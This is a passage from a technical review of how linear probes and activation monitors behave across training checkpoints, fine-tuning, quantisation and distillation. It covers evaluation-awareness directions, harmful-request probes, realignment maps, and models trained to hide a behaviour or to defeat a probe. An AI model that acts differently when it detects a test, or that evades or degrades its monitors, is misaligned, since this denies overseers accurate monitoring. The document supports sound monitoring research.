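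A feature can be present without affecting a task, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimate its effect. They approximate what would happen to the log probability of the wrong continuation minus that of the right one if the feature were zero. With $e_i^c$ for this effect at checkpoint $c$, the checkpoint's share is

$$\frac{\lvert e_i^c\rvert}{\sum_{c'} \lvert e_i^{c'}\rvert}.$$

They applied this to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. The model's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of pretraining. The table gives the shares of four features at three checkpoints.

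| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models move from particular word fragments to more general concepts. The examples fit this, but they come from the ten most influential features at each checkpoint. The researchers interpreted these features by reading the texts that activate them most. The shares also leave out the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next gets the same share at both.

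### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The developers of OLMo-2-7B released checkpoints after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see when a change occurs. On the same kind of paired-item task, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. The model's errors on 400 prompts fell from 194 in the base model to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after preference training, and 48 after the final reinforcement learning.

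The share of right answers rose by 34 percentage points with fine-tuning, and the probe's accuracy rose by about 17. Since the probe could already read most of the pairs in the base model, part of the improvement in answers probably came from better use of information the base model already contained. The paper's release doesn't include the raw data behind these figures, so outsiders can't yet check them.

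Reinforcement learning gave a different result in OLMo 3 7B. On one branch, the developers rewarded the base model for working code without fine-tuning it first. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the results of a refitted probe showed no trend. This would fit the last case in the table of measurements, where the model still represents the property but uses it less well.

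But in another measurement from the same paper, also taken during training on a coding reward, the refitted probe fell from 0.864 to 0.792. A probe frozen on the base model fell further, to 0.714. The property seems to have become less decodable, and its direction also seems to have shifted. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't explain why one refitted probe declined and the other didn't. The lack of a trend in the other probe comes from only five checkpoints of a single run, so it is weak evidence that the representation stayed the same.

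### Evaluation awareness from stage to stage

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also followed its direction through four training stages of Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final reasoning model. The base models already separated test prompts from ordinary ones to some extent. The separation improved with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The directions from the three later stages have cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another (angles under 4 degrees). Their cosine similarity with the base model's direction is 0.72 for the 7B model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 for the 32B model (about 34 degrees).

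Models also mentioned tests more often after fine-tuning. The share of responses rated above zero rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger. In the larger model it rose again at the last stage, from 3.8% to 6.1%, although the direction had hardly changed. The effect of steering also grew with every stage. Both results suggest that later training can change how a model uses a direction even when the direction itself stays nearly the same.

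However, every direction came from the same 16 pairs of prompts about a real user or an AI evaluator. A cosine of 0.998 shows that these prompts produce almost the same difference in activations at each later stage, but the model's representation of tests in general may still have changed. Noël's directions also agreed almost perfectly when the framing stayed the same, and much less when it changed.

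An unrelated contrast, such as "a tall user" and "a short user", would serve as a control. If its directions also agreed at 0.998 after fine-tuning and at about 0.72 with the base model, the figures would reflect how much each stage changes activations in general, rather than anything specific to evaluation. Repeating the measurement with several framings would show whether the whole family of directions shifts at fine-tuning.

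### Authorship in six families of models

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares a representation at each training stage with the model's answers to a direct question about it, and also locates where in the network the change occurs. None of the studies above does both. It uses six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, and the question is whether a German text was written by a person or an AI.

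Laubrock used 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. To score an answer, he subtracted the log probability of "Mensch" (human) from that of "KI" (AI). This gives a graded preference even when the model always chooses the same word. He reports how well a score separates the two kinds of text as

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUROC}),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Guessing gives 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUROC of 0.36 gives −0.5.

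Probes at two thirds of the models' depth had a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. A classifier that used only words and word pairs did at least as well, with 1.73 on the chats, so the probes' scores show only that information about authorship was easy to read, not that the models computed authorship.

The answers hardly reflected it. Many had a $d'$ near zero, and some were clearly negative. A general preference for answering "human" can't explain a negative value, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. With identical prompts, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). On the textbook summaries, for example, Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

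The decline holds on average, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed it with all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried. Giving the models 16 labeled examples improved most of their answers, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

Between the base and the final model, the representation of the text stayed largely in place, while the activations that lead to the answer moved and sometimes lost information. At the positions of the text itself, frozen probes carried over between the two models with almost no loss. The chats are the most informative case, because probes on the other texts were often too close to perfect to show a change, and the largest loss in $d'$ on the chats was 0.16. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. Refitted probes at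 that position also became less accurate in four of the six families on at least one kind of text.

### Combining two checkpoints

Model stitching combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. In two models with checkpoints for each training stage, Laubrock found that the lower layers determined the result. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model expresses its answer at the end, the upper layers should have determined it.

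Supervised fine-tuning lowered the $d'$ of Apertus 1.5 8B's answers on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. A model that combined the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers with the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. In OLMo 2 7B, whose $d'$ fell from −0.12 to −0.50, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline. The early layers therefore contain weights that can cause it. But some combined models scored higher or lower than both of the models they were made from, so stitching layers together is only a rough guide to which layers cause the decline in the original models.

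Activation patching between checkpoints narrows down the position in the prompt. Laubrock ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and copied activations from one into the other at layer 16. The table shows the results for Apertus on the textbook summaries.

| Positions copied | Base model receives fine-tuned activations | Fine-tuned model receives base activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
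| The text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| The question and answer cue after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Replacing the text's activations at this layer changes little, while replacing the activations at later positions reverses the difference between the checkpoints. The text's representation can still matter, because the later positions have already received information from it in lower layers. When Laubrock repeated the exchange at other layers, the text's activations transferred 22 to 46% of the decline to the Apertus base model at layers 2 to 12, but none at any layer in OLMo 2.

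### Negated statements

Laubrock's German texts are private, so he repeated the analysis with Marks and Tegmark's public dataset of statements. On statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training improved several models' answers. The highest possible $d'$ here is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, final | Answers, base | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
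| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False", so their answers are less certain. In the Apertus and OLMo 2 base models, a probe could read the truth of every statement, but the models' answers followed it only weakly or ranked true statements below false ones. Supervised fine-tuning fixed the answers.

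The refitted probes were already perfect, so they couldn't show whether the representation had changed too. It seems to have changed, because a probe fitted on affirmative statements did better on negated ones after fine-tuning. Its $d'$ on negated statements rose from −1.43 to 3.05 in Apertus and from −1.28 to 0.69 in OLMo 2. Of the two directions discussed earlier, the one that represents truth in both kinds of statement appears to have grown relative to the one that reverses with "not".

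Patching confirms this for OLMo 2. Copying only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned model at layer 12 gave the base model 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could use the new representation unchanged. By layer 16, almost all of the improvement came from the positions after the statement. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never transferred more than 23% of the improvement. Fine-tuning changed the statement's representation much more in OLMo 2, even though both models' answers improved by almost the same amount and probes performed perfectly on both.

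### Adding 2,000 labels

To find out why post-training harmed one judgement and repaired the other, Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus. He found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. This is only a correlation, so he also changed the training data.

He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with 1,994 judgements about the authorship of German news texts. These judgements were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal texts come from an AI. Another version added the same texts with a question about their topic. The table gives the $d'$ of the answers about authorship, averaged over three runs.

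| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels made the models' answers much better on three sets but worse than guessing on the chats. The differences between AI and human news seem to be reversed in short messages. Laubrock tested this by fitting a probe on news in the base model, before this training, and applying it to the chats. The probe ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a $d'$ of −0.44. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for random labels.

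A classifier based on the words of the same news texts also classified the chats the wrong way round, but its correlation with those answers was 0.32. When Laubrock controlled for this classifier, the probe's correlation with the answers was still 0.63. Training therefore seems to have made the answers follow a signal that the base model already represented, including where that signal is misleading.

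In nearly every case, frozen probes lost at most 0.02 at the text positions. They lost much more at the last position, even when training on random labels had barely changed the answers. A large shift at the last position therefore shows that training reorganised the activations, but not that the model learned anything useful.

These runs show that a small amount of data can set which way a model reads a property. They don't explain the original decline, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce it. The official fine-tuning used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights, whereas Laubrock trained only small additions to them.

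### Following an audience through training

The Olmo3 series on evaluation awareness comes closest to tracking an audience in this way. Its prompts name two different readers, so its direction contrasts those readers as much as it contrasts a test with ordinary use. The series provides refitted directions, their cosines and steering results at each stage. It doesn't separate the reader from the words that name the reader, and it doesn't swap activations between checkpoints. The probes for users' age or education discussed earlier each came from a single checkpoint of a model, so they don't show how a representation changes during training.

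Laubrock's method would suit the earlier test in which either the user or the user's sister is a doctor. A researcher could give those messages to a base model and its fine-tuned version in the same plain format, ask whether the user is a doctor, and compare the answers with the readings of probes at the end of the user's message. If the fine-tuned model answered better, copying its activations for the message into the base model would test whether fine-tuning had changed what the model records about the user. Copying only the activations after the message would test whether fine-tuning had changed how the model uses that information. The copying has to cover many layers, because in OLMo 2 the contribution of the negated statements was large at layer 12 and gone by layer 20.

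## Does a probe fitted on one checkpoint still work on the next?

The shop might compress its chatbot to save memory, or fine-tune it on last month's conversations, and keep using the complaint probe it fitted on the old version. This frozen probe can stop working even if a probe refitted on the new version would still detect complaints easily.

### A shift and a turn

In the first worked example, the direction (3, 1) with a threshold of 9 separated three complaints from three other messages. Suppose one update adds (3, 0) to every activation, and another rotates every activation 90 degrees counterclockwise about the origin, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The table shows each message's score on the frozen probe.

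| Message | Original | Score | After the shift | Score | After the turn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | (3, 1) | 10 | (6, 1) | 19 | (−1, 3) | 0 |
| Complaint | (4, 3) | 15 | (7, 3) | 24 | (−3, 4) | −5 |
| Complaint | (5, 2) | 17 | (8, 2) | 26 | (−2, 5) | −1 |
| Other | (1, 2) | 5 | (4, 2) | 14 | (−2, 1) | −5 |
| Other | (2, 0) | 6 | (5, 0) | 15 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Other | (0, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | 10 | (−1, 0) | −3 |

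After either update, the probe gets only three of the six messages right. It labels every message a complaint after the shift and none after the turn. AUROC falls to 0.5 after the turn but stays at 1 after the shift, because every complaint still scores higher than every other message. Raising the threshold to 18 fixes the errors caused by the shift. No threshold fixes those caused by the turn, but a refitted probe with the direction (−1, 3) would classify all six messages correctly.

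### Twelve updates to two models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The four probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among others that only sound unsafe.

Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. The other seven are forms of fine-tuning. Three of these use LoRA to train a small addition to the weights on general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information. Three more merge those additions into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trains an addition for refusals on a quantised model. Duan tested each probe at six layers and fitted it on five subsamples of the training data. This gave 2,520 combinations, or cells. The total would have been higher, but three forms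 of quantisation were available only for Qwen.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
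| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. However, the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight fine-tuned models, so they are weaker evidence about the next fine-tuning run than their number suggests. The table also can't show that QLoRA is worse than LoRA, because QLoRA used only the refusal data while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of data. The table reports changes in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the good results for quantisation don't show that the old thresholds still work.

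Across all updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57.1% of cells for the personal information probes, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for unsafe requests. Part of this ranking comes from the AUROC scale. The median AUROC before the update was 0.848 for personal information and 0.993 for unsafe requests. If the scores follow normal distributions, a fall of 0.05 from these medians removes about 19% of the separation $d'$ for personal information and about 35% for unsafe requests, so the unsafe request probes have to deteriorate more to reach the 0.05 threshold. But the personal information probes did deteriorate more, with a median fall of 0.089, equivalent to about 31% of their separation, compared with about 8% for unsafe requests. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the activations that these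 probes read.

Duan also tried to predict the damage from facts known before the update, such as the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original score. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 for a kind of update absent from the predictor's training data, compared with 0.58 for the best table of averages. The predictor had almost no advantage on a new model (0.67 against 0.64), but the study had only two models, so it could learn from only one at a time. The predictions could help someone decide which probes to retest first.

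### Fitting a map back to the old activations

Refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cells where Duan tried them, so the properties were mostly still decodable. Refitting needs new activations for labelled examples, however. Realignment needs no labels:

1. Run the original and the updated model on the same unlabelled texts, and record each text's activation in both, $x_i$ and $x'_i$.
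2. Fit a map that turns the updated activations back into the original ones.
3. Pass each new activation through the map before giving it to the frozen probe.

Duan fits one map for each combination of model, update and layer, but doesn't specify its form or what the fitting minimises. A common choice is an affine map, a matrix $A$ plus a constant $c$, fitted by least squares:

$$\min_{A,\,c}\; \sum_i \lVert A x'_i + c - x_i \rVert^2.$$

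For the turned messages, the fitted map is a quarter turn in the opposite direction. It sends (−1, 3) back to (3, 1), which scores 10 again. For the shifted messages, $c = (-3, 0)$ and $A$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The old threshold therefore works again in both cases. With two components, three pairs of activations are enough to determine the map, provided the activations don't lie on a line. With the 3,584 components of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, it takes at least 3,585 pairs, unless the researcher restricts the map or penalises large weights.

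Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The criterion was lenient, since a cell counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, but the average results were much better than it required. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on wrongly paired activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models' activations for the same text.

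*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a more severe failure that a similar repair fixed. Probes on a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Probes moved between models trained from different random starting points also performed at chance. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored full performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, so the activations had also stretched or sheared in some directions.

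Realignment can't restore information that training has removed. Dingeto shows this with the small language model Pythia-160M, trained with an extra objective to keep certain words decodable. Refitted probes detected with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 whether one of these words had recently occurred. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without the extra objective, probes refitted again reached only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps they reached 0.79 to 0.81. Probes on a model that never had the objective reached 0.77 to 0.79. Training that rewards a low probe score can also make a frozen probe uninformative.

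### Probes that survive distillation

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes worked almost as well after far more fine-tuning. He fitted probes on four base models with the 450 prompts of XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). He then applied them unchanged to distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base models on about 800,000 examples written with the help of a stronger reasoning model.

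| Base model | Base probe, base model | Base probe, distilled model | Refitted probe, distilled model | Angle between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The angle is measured between the two models' difference-of-means directions. On the developers' own chat versions of the same base models, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027, and the angles were 17 to 34 degrees.

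A turn of 35 degrees costs less than one might expect. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equally wide, round clouds, with their centres $d'$ standard deviations apart. Scoring them along a direction that is off by an angle $\theta$ shrinks the gap between the centres to $d'\cos\theta$ and leaves the spread unchanged, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

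where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The refitted probe on the distilled Llama scores 0.930, which makes $d'$ about 2.09. With an angle of 35.1 degrees, the formula predicts 0.886 for the frozen probe, and the actual figure is 0.897. The frozen probes did slightly better than predicted on all four distilled models, perhaps because part of the turn is in directions that the probe ignores. The formula doesn't hold when the clouds are long and thin, as in the earlier example of a 10-degree turn, so the angle alone doesn't show whether a probe will transfer.

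The probes' thresholds transferred less well than their rankings. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled models. But their AUROC for separating harmless requests from toxic ones changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. The scores of both groups must have risen, much as they did for the shifted messages. Checking only AUROC would have missed the extra false alarms.

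### Why do the results differ?

The three sets of results come from very different experiments. Dingeto doesn't say explicitly which models the failed probes came from, but they appear to be the small transformers Dingeto trained on synthetic stories.

| | LoRA fine-tuning | Distillation | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 and 7 billion parameters | 7 to 32 billion parameters | 8 layers, activations of 256 components |
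| Training after the probe was fitted | Small additions to the weights | About 800,000 examples | 1,500 steps |
| Property | Four properties of requests | Unsafe or only alarming | Details of a story, such as a name |
| Activation | Last token, with chat formatting | Average of last 8 tokens, no chat formatting | One position in the story |
| Frozen probe | Median AUROC change of −0.04 | AUROC change of −0.011 to +0.010 | Near chance |

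The property being probed explains part of the difference. Duan's probe for unsafe requests also uses XSTest, and its median change was only −0.005, in line with the results for distilled models. Most of the decline Duan reports is in the other three probes.

But XSTest probes can also get worse after fine-tuning. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The AUROC of ordinary frozen probes on XSTest fell by 0.048 to 0.098. In the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA training on 256 examples lowered it by 0.081, while training on 512 lowered it by 0.051. The number of training examples does not reliably predict the drop, since about 800,000 examples of other material lowered AUROC less. Training on refusals may do more harm because it directly changes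 how the model responds to unsafe requests.

The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because Tsatsos repeated his test at every layer with difference-of-means directions and the largest loss was 0.030.

Which token a probe reads may matter more. In Laubrock's study, frozen probes carried over much better on the tokens of the text than at the last position. The probes that still worked after distillation read only tokens of the request itself, while Duan's read the last token of a prompt in chat format. Repeating Duan's benchmark at both positions would test this.

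The failure during continued training probably has more to do with the stage of training. Other runs with the small story models lasted 3,000 steps, so 1,500 further steps would be a large share of a model's training. The model's representations may still have been changing quickly, whereas the other studies started from models that had finished pretraining. This is a guess, because none of the studies varied one factor at a time. Fitting a probe partway through a larger model's pretraining and testing it at intervals until the end would give better evidence.

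### Describing activations by their distance from examples

Instead of mapping new activations back to the old ones, a researcher can describe them in a way that a turn doesn't affect. A relative representation replaces an activation $h(x)$ with its angles to the activations of $k$ fixed example texts, called anchors:

$$r_j(x) = \arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_j)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_j)\rVert}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,k.$$

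The probe then reads these $k$ angles. In the example, the complaint at (3, 1) makes an angle of 18.4 degrees with the message at (2, 0). After the turn, they are at (−1, 3) and (0, 2), and the angle is still 18.4 degrees. The shift changes the angle to 9.5 degrees, so relative representations don't protect against every kind of drift.

Because every model produces the same number of angles, a probe can transfer even between models with different numbers of layers and components. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector, which they call a global representation, before computing the angles. They chose which model's probe to transfer by testing it on other models, without using labels from the new one. The transferred probes kept 85 to 99% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe fitted on the new model. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between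 Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models' activations have the same number of components.

A probe fitted on a different model to predict whether a solution to a maths problem will be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance, while one fitted on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79. Successful transfer doesn't prove that two models compute the same property, because a probe that relies on wording will also transfer if both models have similar activations for similarly worded texts.

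Bakker and Louizos also tested relative representations after the refusal training described above. The table averages results from six layers for the ordinary and single-layer probes. The global probe reads all six layers together.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Relative, single layer | Relative, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

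The global probes clearly held up best, which may be mostly because they combine six layers. An ordinary probe fitted on the same six layers would test this. The advantage probably doesn't come from angles staying the same when activations turn. Angles stay the same only if the anchor activations are recomputed with the updated model, and these results use the old ones. In the example, the turned complaint at (−1, 3) makes an angle of 108.4 degrees with the anchor's old activation at (2, 0). When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors, the global probes usually did about the same or worse. On the larger model, the single-layer relative probes also lost more than the ordinary ones.

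### A stale probe or a changed belief?

A frozen probe's score can also fall because the model's beliefs have changed. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) studied models fine-tuned on invented documents, a method for giving a model chosen beliefs. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated made-up companies and people as real. The paper compared training the chat model directly with grafting, which trains the base model and then adds the resulting weight change to the chat model.

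They fitted truth probes on the original chat models, using unrelated facts, then applied them to the fine-tuned models. The AUROC measures how well the probes separate real entities from fictional or made-up ones. The answer gap is the average probability the model gives to real entities being real, minus the average it gives to made-up entities being real, in percentage points.

| Model | Version | Answer gap | Frozen probe, AUROC |
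|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 87 | 0.84 |
| | Trained directly | 31 | 0.65 |
| | Grafted | 70 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Original | 78 | 0.84 |
| | Trained directly | 23 | 0.82 |
| | Grafted | 66 | 0.83 |

In Qwen, the probe's readings and the model's answers changed together, so the probe may be correctly detecting that the model separates fact from fiction less well, or it may no longer fit the model's activations. After a second stage of training, which taught the models to hide the behaviour described in the documents, the frozen probe's AUROC rose again, from 0.65 to 0.75 in the directly trained model. If each round of training had only moved the activations further from the probe, the AUROC should have kept falling.

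In Llama, the answers changed just as much, but the probe's AUROC barely moved. The model may have become more likely to call made-up entities real while still ranking most of them below real ones, a change AUROC wouldn't detect. Or the probe may read something that no longer determines the answers.

A researcher could tell a stale probe from a changed belief by refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model, using ordinary facts that the training shouldn't have affected, then applying it to the made-up entities. If the refitted probe scores well on held-out facts but doesn't separate the entities, the model's representation of them has probably changed. If it separates them as well as the original probe did, the old probe was stale. Realignment can serve the same purpose, but the researcher should leave texts about the entities out of the fitting. Otherwise, the map would learn to convert their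 new representation back into the old one and hide the change.
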